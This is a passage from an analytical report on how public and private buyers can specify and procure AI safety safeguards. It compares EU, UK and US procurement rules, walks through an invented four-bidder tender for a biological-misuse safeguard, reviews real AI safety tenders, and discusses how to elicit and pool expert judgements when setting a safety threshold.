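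US federal rules on organisational conflicts of interest have traditionally been stricter about existing products than about new systems. A contractor that writes the complete specification for an existing type of product generally may not supply that product for a period afterwards. Firms that have done the development work on a new system are treated more leniently, because officials regard their advantage as unavoidable and not unfair. Many AI safeguards are still in development, so the more lenient treatment might often apply.

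For biological safeguards, the EU approach seems more workable than a ban. Few organisations understand both the biology and the models, so a buyer that barred its advisers from bidding could have no bidders left. Disclosure is an imperfect remedy, though, because the buyer can give other bidders the documents and pilot data, but the adviser also knows which options the buyer rejected and what worries each of its officials most.

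Two rules on specifications limit how much an adviser can gain. Article 42 allows a buyer to specify the performance it wants, precisely enough for bidders to understand the contract and for the buyer to award it. The buyer may not normally name a particular make or one supplier's process, and if it has to, it must add "or equivalent". Under Article 44, a buyer that asks for a certificate from a particular accredited testing body must accept one from an equivalent body. A safeguard tender built around one firm's private benchmark would be open to challenge under these rules.

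### Four bidders and three rounds

Suppose a national research agency runs an AI model for biologists at universities and hospitals. It wants a safeguard that stops novices from getting useful help with a biological weapon but still lets researchers work. The firms and figures in this example are invented.

The agency begins with a market consultation, in which a biosecurity firm, B, runs a pilot and helps to draft a test. As in Amazon's trial, novices will write attack plans with and without the model, and experts will score them. Here, the model will have the safeguard switched on. The agency decides that the average score with the model may exceed the average without it by at most 10% of the scale. It states the harm, this measure and this pass mark in its notice, attaches the draft test and explains that it will settle the remaining details during the dialogue. Protection will count for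 60% of the award, usefulness to legitimate researchers for 20% and price for 20%. The notice also provides for dropping the lowest-scoring solution after the second round.

Because B decides to bid, the agency gives every applicant the pilot results and its relevant correspondence with B, and extends the deadline. It then invites four firms. A offers a filter that screens questions and answers. B would check users' identities and give sensitive answers only to vetted researchers. C would retrain the model to remove dangerous knowledge, and D would look for users who split a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces.

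In the first round, each firm submits an outline and meets the agency alone. Firm A asks whether the novices may write in languages other than English. The agency says yes and, because the answer affects every bidder, sends the question and answer to all four firms without naming A. Firm D warns that the draft test would miss requests split across several conversations, and explains in confidence how its product detects them. D would profit from a test built around its strength, so the agency asks its own experts whether a novice would really behave this way. They think so. The agency then drafts one sentence saying that novices may spread a request over several conversations, and asks D for permission to circulate it. D agrees to share only that sentence.

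At the start of the second round, all four firms comment on the revised test. The agency decides how many novices to use and how to score refusals, then runs a small version of the test on each firm's prototype. Each firm sees only its own results. C's retrained model has lost much of its knowledge of ordinary microbiology. C comes last on the published criteria and leaves.

The third round is mostly about the contract, including how soon a supplier must repeat the test when the agency updates its model. The agency notices that A's filter and B's identity checks would work well together, so it asks each firm for permission to describe its design to the other. A agrees but B refuses, so the agency has to take separate tenders, even though a combination might have protected the model better.

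| Stage | All bidders receive | Agency keeps private | Fixed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Harm, measure, pass mark, draft test, award criteria, B's pilot results | Applicants' confidential business information | Harm, measure, pass mark, award criteria |
| Round 1 | The answer on languages, the sentence on split requests | Four outlines, D's detection method | Which languages and kinds of request the test covers |
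| Round 2 | The complete test | Prototypes and their results | The test, the three firms that continue |
| Round 3 | Contract terms that apply to everyone | Designs and draft prices | Those common terms |
| Final tenders | Deadline and format | The complete tenders | Everything except permitted clarifications and final terms |

The directive requires the buyer to fix its needs and criteria at the start and restricts changes to the tenders at the end. After each round, the agency chose what else to fix. It had good reason to settle the test before scoring the prototypes, because bidder C could otherwise have complained that it lost under rules that later changed.

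The final scores show why the criteria have to stay fixed.

| Bidder | Protection | Usefulness | Price | Total with published weights (60/20/20) | Total with altered weights (50/30/20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 78 | 74 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 75 | 73 | 74 |
| D | 75 | 90 | 60 | 75 | 76.5 |

Bidder A wins under the published weights. Moving ten points from protection to usefulness would have given the contract to Bidder D, and an official who preferred D could have found a respectable reason to move them.

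The agency may now ask A to correct an inconsistent staffing figure or agree payment dates. It may not relax the pass mark to 15%, because C, or a firm that never applied, might have competed under the looser rule. It also could not add radiological weapons to the contract if a new version of its model turned out to be dangerous in that field too. That would probably need a new tender, which is a serious drawback when the model changes every few months. Burnett and Oder advise settling, before final tenders, how the contract may change during its life. This would help with foreseeable updates, such as repeating the same test on a new model.

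A private developer could run the same competition and ignore most of these restrictions. It could relax the pass mark for A, invite a fifth firm in the last round or, without a confidentiality agreement, show A's design to B. Bidders know this and will be more guarded. A developer that wants them to speak freely could copy the two rules that protect them most. It would agree in writing to get a firm's approval for each disclosure and not to change the award criteria after seeing the solutions. It could still revise the pass mark, as long as it tells all the bidders and gives them time to respond.

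### Other routes to the same end

The innovation partnership, which the EU added in 2014, is for a buyer that needs something not available on the market. The buyer selects one or more partners to do research and development in phases, and can end the partnership after any phase. If the result meets the agreed performance and cost, the buyer then purchases it. Most of the development happens after the award, unlike in competitive dialogue, where firms work out a solution beforehand. This would suit a safeguard that no firm can yet demonstrate, but the buyer has to choose its partners by how likely they seem to succeed.

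The UK replaced its version of the EU rules with the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025. Under the Act's competitive flexible procedure, a public buyer can design its own competition, as long as the design is proportionate to the contract. The buyer can hold several rounds of dialogue and, if its tender documents provide for it, refine the award criteria before asking for final tenders. In the example, the agency could have clarified what it meant by usefulness after seeing the prototypes. Refining the criteria lets a buyer use what it learns, but brings back some of the risk of steering that the EU rule was meant to prevent.

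US federal procurement rules have long encouraged agencies to talk to industry before they ask for proposals. Agencies publish requests for information and draft requests for proposals, and hold industry conferences and individual meetings. An agency that gives one firm specific information needed to prepare a proposal must make it available to everyone, but should not reveal a firm's confidential business strategy. The government began rewriting its procurement regulation in 2025, so the current wording of these rules and of the conflict rules may differ.

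Of these methods, the US draft request for proposals is the closest to consultation on a safety requirement, because everyone comments on the same text before it becomes final. Firms can object to a vague measure or an unworkable test without disclosing their own products. But they have little reason to reveal a better solution at this stage, and a protected dialogue gives them more reason to do so.

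### The proposed EU reform

Competitive dialogue may not remain a separate procedure. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the three main procurement directives with a single regulation, according to the press release reproduced in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026). The regulation would have three procedures instead of five: an open procedure, a "dynamic" procedure for buyers who draw on a standing pool of suppliers, and an innovation procedure. Mondaq's *New EU Public Procurement Regime* explains that a buyer could negotiate in the open and dynamic procedures without giving a reason, so buyers would have little need to argue that a project is complex enough.

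The innovation procedure is the most relevant to safety requirements. A buyer would start from a "societal challenge" for which it had found no suitable existing solution, and would have to consult the market, normally for at least two months. It would also design a framework for assessing proposals, then test the eligible ones for up to two years. If several solutions succeeded, it could award contracts to all of them. The research agency might then have bought both A's filter and B's identity checks without having to show either firm the other's design before buying. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* adds that companies would generally keep the intellectual property they develop in the procedure.

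Compulsory consultation would bring in outside knowledge earlier, but advisers would also become bidders more often. A two-year testing phase could outlast several generations of models. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Overhaul Of EU Public Procurement Rules* (2026) describes powers to favour suppliers from the EU and from countries with relevant trade commitments, and in some cases to exclude others. An agency that used these powers could lose access to a specialist whose advice it needed.

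None of this is law yet. In late November 2026, the European Parliament's committee had not yet appointed the member who would lead its work, and technical talks among governments were only starting, according to Legal 500's *Public Procurement Act* (2026). The EU institutions hope to finish negotiations by the end of 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act*. The new rules would apply two years after entering into force, realistically in 2029 or 2030 according to Legal 500's *EU Public Procurement Is Changing* (2026). Until then, a public buyer in the EU that wants to develop a safeguard with bidders must still follow the 2014 directive.

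## What past tenders and AI safety tenders show

The evidence on competitive dialogue consists of surveys of participants, data on which buyers choose which procedure, and a handful of recent tenders for AI safety work. This is weaker evidence than a fair test, in which buyers would use dialogue for half of a set of similar projects and a simpler procedure for the other half, then compare the results.

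### What UK buyers and bidders reported

UK public bodies ran more than 1,200 competitive dialogues between January 2006 and late 2010, when HM Treasury (2010) reviewed them. It surveyed the public team behind each dialogue it could identify, ran a second survey open to anyone interested, and held roundtable discussions with officials, bidders, lawyers and financiers. It compared dialogue mainly with the older negotiated procedure, using people's impressions. It published percentages without the number of respondents, so the figures are best taken as informed opinion.

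In the general survey, 78% of respondents said bidders were more able to offer improved solutions under dialogue than under the negotiated procedure. Over 90% of both public and private respondents said competition lasted throughout the process.

Some 86% of general respondents, but only 55% of public buyers, also said that dialogue had raised the cost of bidding. Bidders at the roundtables said a loser's costs had risen from 2–3% of the contract's value to 5–6%, while a winner's had hardly changed. If they are right, two losing finalists would together spend 10–12% of the contract's value. Almost 15% of survey respondents had taken at least six bidders to the final stage; with six, the five losers would spend 25–30%. The buyer does not pay these costs directly, but firms that lose often will presumably raise their prices or stop bidding.

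Dialogues were slow as well. A separate review of central purchasing by the UK government (2011) put a dialogue at 429 working days, about twenty months, and proposed cutting it to 135, which is still over six months. The government estimated that this would save the suppliers in each dialogue £3 million or more, but it was forecasting the effect of its own proposal. Long procedures also give buyers more time to change their minds. Almost 10% of HM Treasury's respondents were in dialogues that the buyer had cancelled or put on hold, mainly because policy or requirements had changed.

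Late changes, the main cost of an incomplete requirement in the economic models, seem to have become rarer. Before competitive dialogue was introduced, a third of public teams on private finance initiative projects, in which private firms fund and run public facilities, made changes after choosing a preferred bidder. HM Treasury concluded that this practice "appears to be much reduced", but gave no new percentage. The law had meanwhile restricted what a buyer could alter at that stage, so either better requirements or the restriction could explain the fall.

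Bidders complained that ill-prepared buyers used the dialogue stage of a tender as "free consultancy", collecting suggestions and then rewriting their own requirements. HM Treasury called this the most common abuse of the stage and wanted buyers to do this work in market consultation, before the tender opened. But it found that buyers used early talks to attract bidders and rarely to find out which outcomes were achievable. A developer that wants bidders to help define a safety test will probably face the same complaint unless it asks before the tender opens or pays for the help.

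Bidders also behaved roughly as the models of disclosure predict. They told HM Treasury that they often kept their most innovative ideas until late in the dialogue. Fear that buyers would pass their ideas to other firms seems to have been enough to make them hold back, even though people at the roundtables generally accepted that this did not happen often.

### Which projects go to dialogue

Simple comparisons of cost or time between procedures are misleading because buyers do not choose a procedure at random. In their article *Competitive dialogue*, Buccino, Iossa and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,242,090 award notices from the 28 countries then in the EU, covering 2010 to 2017. They estimated that buyers were more likely to use dialogue for larger contracts, for contracts let by national authorities, and for construction, information technology, and research and development. A hospital computer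 system would probably take longer to buy than office cleaning under any procedure, so anyone who compared raw averages would attribute to dialogue a delay caused by the project's difficulty.

The same caution applies to Bajari and colleagues' study of private building contracts in Northern California, which found that buyers negotiated more often on complex projects. In the version published in 2009, which covers 1995 to 2000, they concluded only that auctions "may perform poorly" when projects are complex, designs are incomplete and few bidders are available. They examined what buyers chose but did not compare how otherwise similar buildings turned out. Buyers spending their own money have good reason to choose well, so their choices are some evidence of what works, but they might also negotiate out of habit.

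Selection bias is less of a problem where buyers used dialogue for purchases that did not need it. HM Treasury found dialogues for detergents, work clothing, annual insurance policies and the cleaning of a single school, and 52% of the projects in its survey had a capital value of £5 million or less. It did not compare these dialogues with ordinary tenders for the same things. That comparison would have isolated the cost of the procedure but revealed little about its benefits, because buyers can specify such purchases without dialogue.

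The EU-wide totals do not isolate the effect of dialogue either. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the Public Procurement Directives* (2025) reports that the average number of bids fell from 5.4 in 2006–2010 to 3.4 in 2017–2024, and that the average time from the bid deadline to the award rose from 58 days to 62. Dialogue is unlikely to explain the fall in bids, because buyers were moving towards open tenders, which rose from 73% to 82% of procedures.

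The Commission also estimated that each additional bid lowers the price by an average of 2.5%, so a buyer might pay 5% more if a dialogue deters two firms from bidding. Bajari and colleagues estimated that adapting incomplete highway paving contracts costs 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid. For those contracts, a dialogue would have to prevent between a third and two thirds of the adaptation cost to offset the higher price. This is only a rough guide because the figures come from different kinds of contract in different countries.

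A ban on negotiation can also keep bidders away. In the consultation for the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 2014/23/EU on Concessions, Directive 2014/24/EU on Public Procurement* (2025), 49.3% of respondents were dissatisfied with the flexibility of the rules and 31.3% thought it sufficient. One large French company claimed that firms usually refuse to bid when they cannot negotiate, though a company that prefers to negotiate has a reason to say so.

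### How much AI buyers specified

Recent AI tenders are more relevant, but their public notices mostly describe what the buyer asked for and include little about what it received. The table applies the four parts of a safety requirement to these tenders.

| Tender | Harm | Measure | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (2025) | Buyer names broad areas, such as cyber misuse | Mostly open, with help to novices as one example | Buyer names types of study and leaves the details open | None stated |
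| EU AI Office, five risk lots | Buyer names the category and contractor develops scenarios | Contractor develops it with the buyer | Contractor adapts public tests and builds private ones | Contractor and buyer develop thresholds in workshops |
| NIST (2026) | Buyer decides | Buyer decides | Buyer decides, and suppliers host the models | Buyer decides |
| GOV.UK (2025) | None stated | Value, feasibility and deliverability, without figures | Pilot with users aged 16 to 34 | Go/no-go gates, without figures |

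### What the UK AI Security Institute bought

The UK AI Security Institute, known until early 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In January 2025 DSIT announced that it was considering a framework, an agreement under which it could order research from several approved suppliers. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) estimated the value at £19.5 million over three years. Officials listed nine areas of interest, from chemistry and biology to persuasion, and invited suppliers to an online meeting in February. At the meeting, officials would present their proposal and then take comments to help shape their "procurement strategy". They were therefore asking mainly about how to buy the work, and much less about what level of risk should cause alarm.

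The institute then arranged an industry day for 19 March. DSIT's *AISI Industry Day* (2025) describes the work the institute wanted more precisely than before. For example, it wanted suppliers that could study how far access to advanced AI improves novices' abilities in particular tasks. This specifies a measure but leaves open the tasks and the result needed to pass. Officials chose whom to admit on evidence of expertise. They also said the day was only for networking, gave attendees no advance approval, and promised that firms that stayed away could still compete later. These are sensible protections for equal treatment, although a supplier who spent the day with the institute's researchers would still have learned something about the researchers' priorities.

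In July the institute bought research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities from Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation. It used an existing government purchasing system for AI rather than the planned framework (DSIT, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, 2025). The contract was worth £5 million, twice the initial estimate, and DSIT's notice gives no reason for the increase. Quality counted for 70% of the award, price for 20% and social value for 10%.

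Eighteen organisations submitted tenders, far above the EU average of 3.4, and 13 of them were small or medium-sized. This suggests that at least some safety work attracts plenty of bidders. The earlier meetings may have helped, but £5 million for work on frontier AI might have attracted many bidders anyway.

In the notice, DSIT described the purchase as "high quality research and evaluations" to support decisions about AI security, and did not specify a test or result. The institute seems to have hired a team whose studies it could define later, as models changed. The institute therefore has to decide which results are cause for concern.

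### The EU AI Office pays for help with thresholds

The EU AI Office went further and made developing requirements part of the contract. The office, part of the European Commission, oversees providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It can evaluate their models, and the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. The office planned a €9.08 million tender for technical help, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

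The European Commission's tender *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* has six lots, each a separate contract. Five cover CBRN risks, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks. The sixth is for software and infrastructure for testing AI agents. The tender notice sets out similar tasks for the five risk lots, although their scope varies. The contractor holds several workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, risk scenarios and "corresponding thresholds". It then fits public tests into that framework and builds new tests that stay private to the Commission. It also writes a standard assessment procedure, reports on new developments and carries out studies on demand, including uplift studies.

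The Commission fixed the category of harm but left most of the rest to be worked out. For CBRN risks, someone still has to decide who the attacker is, which steps in an attack matter, what to measure, and how much help from the model is too much. The tender's thresholds are meant to inform later evaluations and are not legally binding pass marks. Keeping tests private prevents developers from training models to pass them, but also from checking their models against them before release.

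This arrangement avoids two problems with competitive dialogue. The contractor is paid for its advice, so it has no reason to complain about giving free advice, and it has already won the contract, so it has less reason to save its best idea for a final tender. But the contractor also supplies studies on demand, so it could earn more if the thresholds it helps to set take a lot of testing to check.

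The CBRN lot went to a consortium led by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, which announced the award in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The other members are SecureBio and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. Nemesys Insights, GovAI and Equistamp are subcontractors. Some of these organisations also work with developers. SecureBio has worked with OpenAI, and Nemesys with Amazon.

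That experience makes them useful to the AI Office, since few others have run such studies. It also means organisations that work with developers are helping a regulator decide when those developers' models are too dangerous. EU rules on advisers who later bid would not solve this, because they protect rival bidders rather than ensure that advisers are independent of the companies under supervision. FAR.AI did not discuss conflicts of interest in its announcement, although the contract may well deal with them.

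The budget looks small for the task. If the lots were equal, each would get about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year over the three years that FAR.AI expects to work. An uplift trial can need hundreds of participants, as Amazon's did, so one lot probably could not pay for many such trials. The timing is also awkward, because FAR.AI announced its selection in February 2026, about six months after some of the AI Act's rules took effect. FAR.AI described the risk models and thresholds it would produce but did not include any, so readers cannot judge their quality from the announcement.

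A private developer could improve on this by paying one group to draft its thresholds and inviting different organisations to bid for the testing. This would require an extra contract, and the field is so small that the developer may struggle to find two groups that do not already work together.

### NIST keeps the evaluation in-house

In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a much narrower request to suppliers. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced AI models for national security risks, wanted companies to host open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. NIST published a "sources sought" notice, which agencies use to find out who could do a job before any formal competition begins. According to Weslan Hansen of the trade outlet MeriTalk, it wanted firms that could set up newly released models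 quickly, run them accurately and reliably, and expand capacity rapidly, without keeping the data from the runs.

This requirement is much easier to write down than a safety threshold, because NIST does the evaluation itself and buys only the service of running the models. Suppliers can still help by telling the agency how quickly they can set up a model, so that it does not set a deadline they cannot meet. The rule on data was less open to discussion, presumably because a host that kept sensitive test questions could leak them.

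NIST asked for answers by 10 March and expected to issue a formal request for quotations by 31 March. That left at most three weeks, which is enough to correct an unrealistic delivery time but probably not to redesign the purchase. A developer could divide its own work in the same way, consulting specialists at length about the harm and asking hosting companies only about hosting.

### The staged tender for GOV.UK

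DSIT left much more open when it looked for companies to build AI agents into GOV.UK, the UK government's website for public services. Its approach shows how a buyer can stage a purchase when it does not yet know what the technology can do, though this was not a safety tender. DSIT's *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025) sets out three phases. Officials had already explored the technology with AI vendors in the first. A pilot in 2025–26 would then test agents that guide people aged 16 to 34 through choices about education, apprenticeships and careers. A national service would follow in 2026–27 only if the project passed a series of go/no-go gates. DSIT kept the scope of that last phase flexible so that it could use what it learned from the pilot.

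Vendors in the first phase probably had a head start, because they had worked with officials before DSIT published its notice on 25 March 2025. Newcomers had six days to prepare for a 30-minute webinar. DSIT promised to make a recording available, which gave everyone the same account of the plan, but newcomers still hadn't explored the technology with the buyer.

The staged approach suits a fast-moving technology better than a specification fixed years in advance. A developer buying a new safeguard could also run a small trial first and commit to a larger contract only if the trial succeeds. Deciding what counts as success is difficult. DSIT wanted the service to prove valuable, feasible and deliverable, but it gave no figures for these in the notice. It also didn't name a harm that would stop the project, such as an agent steering a seventeen-year-old away from a course she was eligible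 for. It may have done so in later documents. If officials set the pass mark after seeing the pilot results, they will know which mark the product can meet, and anyone who wants the project to continue will have a reason to argue for that mark.

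## What experiments and surveys show about asking expert panels

Most of the buyers in these AI tenders put off choosing a pass mark. Whoever chooses one later will have to rely partly on expert judgement, because there is little data. Researchers have tested several ways of questioning experts, usually with questions whose answers the researchers could look up afterwards. Other researchers have surveyed experts on which safety measures AI developers should adopt. The experiments are useful for deciding how to run a panel, but the surveys are much less useful for setting a pass mark.

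### Delphi panels

The Delphi method originated at RAND in the late 1940s. A facilitator sends each expert a questionnaire to answer in private, shows everyone a summary of the answers without names, and then asks again. After a few rounds, the mean or median of the final answers becomes the group's judgement. Because nobody knows who gave which answer, a junior specialist can contradict a famous one, and anyone can change their mind without embarrassment.

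In the classical version of Delphi, the first round has no set questions. The experts name the issues that matter, and the facilitator builds the questionnaire from their replies. This round is the part of Delphi closest to eliciting a safety requirement, because a developer that doesn't know where novices get stuck cannot write good questions about it. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reports that experimenters have invariably skipped this round, so the experimental evidence is about getting better answers to questions already chosen.

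Delphi does fairly well at that narrower task. In the studies Rowe and Wright reviewed, Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five cases, less accurate in one and tied in one. They also beat the plain average of people who had never interacted in twelve cases, though by a smaller margin, and lost in two and tied in two. An earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured methods.

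Many of the participants were students, and some of the tasks were almanac questions such as the diameter of Jupiter. Someone who doesn't know the answer will sensibly move towards the group's average, even though the rest of the group doesn't know either. A 1971 study instead used computing company staff and naval personnel. Its panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on other questions.

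Feedback between rounds also affects accuracy. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright had people reconsider their forecasts after seeing the group's averages, the members' reasons, or no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the others, but their accuracy improved the most. A developer that circulates only an average score is probably leaving out the most useful feedback, the experts' reasons.

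Answers usually converge over the rounds, but this does not necessarily mean they are getting better. In one experiment, the quality of estimates rose up to the fourth round. In another, accuracy rose up to the third and then fell. Rowe and Wright suggest that three rounds are generally enough, and note that people tend to drop out after each round.

### Adding a discussion

Misunderstandings are hard to clear up in a Delphi panel because the experts never talk to one another. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a discussion. Each expert first looks into the question and privately gives a best estimate with a lower and an upper bound. A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates, and the members compare their evidence and how they interpreted the question. They don't have to agree. Each then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines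 these with a formula.

Discussion could make group members' errors more alike, which would reduce the benefit of averaging their answers. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues used data from a forecasting tournament in which 150 participants answered questions about world events. They report that the correlation between group members' answers was effectively the same before and after discussion.

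Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol with fourteen questions about the Great Barrier Reef, where monitoring would soon supply the true answers. The questions covered topics such as sea temperature and the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, and the team could eventually score thirteen of them. Of the 305 people invited, 76 answered the first round and 58 finished.

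In the second round, the median group had an error score of 0.027, compared with 0.035 for the median individual (zero is perfect). The typical group's ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% after it, compared with 80% for a well-calibrated group. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. There was no control group, so part of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions a second time.

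Some of the improvement clearly came from correcting mistakes. One participant had put the starfish density at 60 per survey tow, then apologised during the discussion and changed it to 0.6, when the true value was 0.14. Two of the fourteen questions were ambiguous even though the agencies that collect the data had checked them for clarity. A question about "meaningful" help to a novice would surely be more likely to be ambiguous.

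Hemming and colleagues found no important correlation between participants' accuracy and either their years of experience or their self-rated expertise, and the most accurate participants were not among those their peers had recommended. Groups of five to nine people did about as well as all 58 combined. This is encouraging for a developer, since a panel of about ten is affordable and the whole exercise took five weeks, mostly by email. Panelists still need some relevant knowledge, though. The participants in this study knew enough to understand the questions, and the reef data included no military secrets, whereas some knowledge about weapons is secret.

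### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions. These "seed" questions come from the experts' field, and the organiser knows the answers or soon will.

Experts usually answer each seed question with three numbers: a middle estimate, a low value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall below the range, one above it and nine in each half. The method scores how well the expert's record fits this pattern. It also scores how narrow the ranges are, because an expert could catch every true value with ranges too wide to be useful. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

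Suppose that expert A scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for narrowness, B scores 0.3 and 2, and C scores 0.001 and 4. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.004. If the cut-off for calibration is 0.01, C gets no weight, even though C's very precise answers might have impressed people in a meeting. A and B get 45% and 55% of the weight.

Many real experts do badly on such questions. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the record to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They used about 80% of each study's seed questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test those weights. Panels weighted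 this way scored better than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies because they gave narrower ranges, though their calibration was slightly worse.

That score favours Cooke's method, though, because its weights reward the same two qualities. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection to an earlier comparison, in which the method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. Distance from the true value is a more neutral measure. On it, the plain average of the experts' middle estimates had 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted panels and 1.46 times the error of panels that combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them well, which a developer can do without seed questions.

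In one food-safety study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. Their middle estimates averaged 533, but when Cooke and colleagues combined the experts' full ranges, the middle of the result was close to 200, whether or not they weighted the experts by performance.

Ranges are also easy to combine badly. If one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging the end points produces a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. Cooke and colleagues call this a severe mistake and combine the underlying probabilities instead, which gives a result spread between 0 and 11. The IDEA protocol still recommends averaging the end points, and *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* calls the evidence mixed and the simpler method a reasonable option.

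Critics doubt that a handful of seed questions can identify the best experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, whereas the studies in Cooke's record average about twelve questions each. To test whether differences between experts are only luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. The shuffled panels did not look much like the real ones, so the differences between experts seem to be real, although twelve questions may still measure them poorly.

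Another problem is that many seed questions about AI would be related. A model that does well on one biology test will probably do well on the next, so ten questions about such tests contain less information than ten independent ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated eight experts answering twenty related questions. The version of the method that optimises the weights gave almost all the weight to one or two experts and gained little or nothing on new questions. A version without optimisation clearly beat equal weights, so a developer that wants to use performance weights should probably choose that version.

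### Five estimates and a 15% trigger

The formula used to combine experts' answers can decide what a developer does. Suppose a developer has promised to add a safeguard if its panel puts the chance that a model has a certain dangerous capability above 15%. Five experts answer 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The developer would have to add the safeguard if it used the mean, which is 21%, but not if it used the median, which is 10%.

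The mean is 21% and the median is 10%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability to odds, so 20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25. The fifth root of the product of the five odds is about 0.19, which converts back to a probability of about 16% (0.19 divided by 1.19). The developer must therefore add the safeguard under the mean and the geometric mean of odds, but not under the median.

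The table shows how much depends on the highest estimate.

| Pooling rule | All five estimates | Highest estimate falls from 60% to 40% | Highest estimate left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21% | 17% | 11% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 16% | 14% | 10% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The best rule depends on why one expert said 60%. If she has seen a test that the others have not, the median discards the panel's most important information, but if she misread the question, as the participant with 60 starfish seems to have done, the mean lets her mistake affect the decision. A discussion before the final estimates could reveal the reason, which would help more than a more sophisticated formula.

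Performance weights could also resolve this, but only if the seed questions are good. If the other four experts share the remaining weight equally, the weighted mean exceeds 15% once the expert who estimated 60% has about 8% of the weight.

The rule for combining estimates also affects what an adviser with a stake in the outcome gains by exaggerating. An expert who believes 40% and wants the safeguard can raise the geometric mean above the threshold by saying 60%, but she cannot move the median that way. The median therefore suits a panel whose members have strong interests, although it ignores a well-founded minority warning.

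A developer should fix the rule before it sees the estimates, for the same reason that a public buyer fixes its award criteria before it sees the solutions. If the developer thinks missing a dangerous capability is much worse than adding an unnecessary safeguard, it can openly lower the trigger, say to 8%. That is more honest than choosing a formula because it gives a cautious answer.

### How far the experiments carry over to AI

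A safety threshold depends on many facts that resemble the reef questions. Experts can estimate how many novices would complete a laboratory step, how long a trial would take or what a new model will score on a test. Some of these can serve as seed questions, because the developer can check the answers within months. But severe harm is rare, so nobody can build a long record of predicting it. An expert who predicts test scores well may also know very little about attackers.

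A panel could estimate how much more often an attack would succeed with Amazon's pass mark of 10% of the scale than with one of 5%. But choosing between them also means deciding whether people should accept the extra risk, and no seed question can show which expert is right about that.

The researchers in these experiments also wanted only the answers, and a group's estimate of 60% had no serious consequences. On a developer's panel, a high estimate could delay a release, so some members would have more reason to distort their answers. Anonymity protects members from social pressure but does not remove that incentive.

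Experts may be especially weak at predicting how fast AI will change. Rowe and Wright cite evidence from other fields that expertise helps more in judging current conditions than in forecasting change. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, said recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what a model can do in practice, so this doesn't show that experts underrate every danger. But a developer that used such a forecast to schedule its next dangerous-capability test could run it too late. It would do better to ask a panel about the model it has now and ask again when the model changes.

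Experts may, however, overestimate the likelihood of catastrophic harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that subject experts often put much higher probabilities on extreme outcomes than people with strong forecasting records do. The same panel could therefore underestimate how soon a capability will arrive and overestimate the chance that it leads to disaster. A developer should ask about the two separately and not correct every answer in the same direction.

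### What experts say developers should do

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do, and 51 (55%) replied. About 98% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that these companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, have third parties audit their models, restrict how people use them, and carry out red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

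*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts in fields including AI safety, weapons, critical infrastructure and discrimination. They judged many of the 27 mitigations they considered effective and technically feasible, and particularly favoured outside scrutiny, proactive evaluation and transparency. Expert opinion is weaker evidence than a trial of the mitigations. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because several developers have adopted many of these measures and the debate is now about how well they carry them out.

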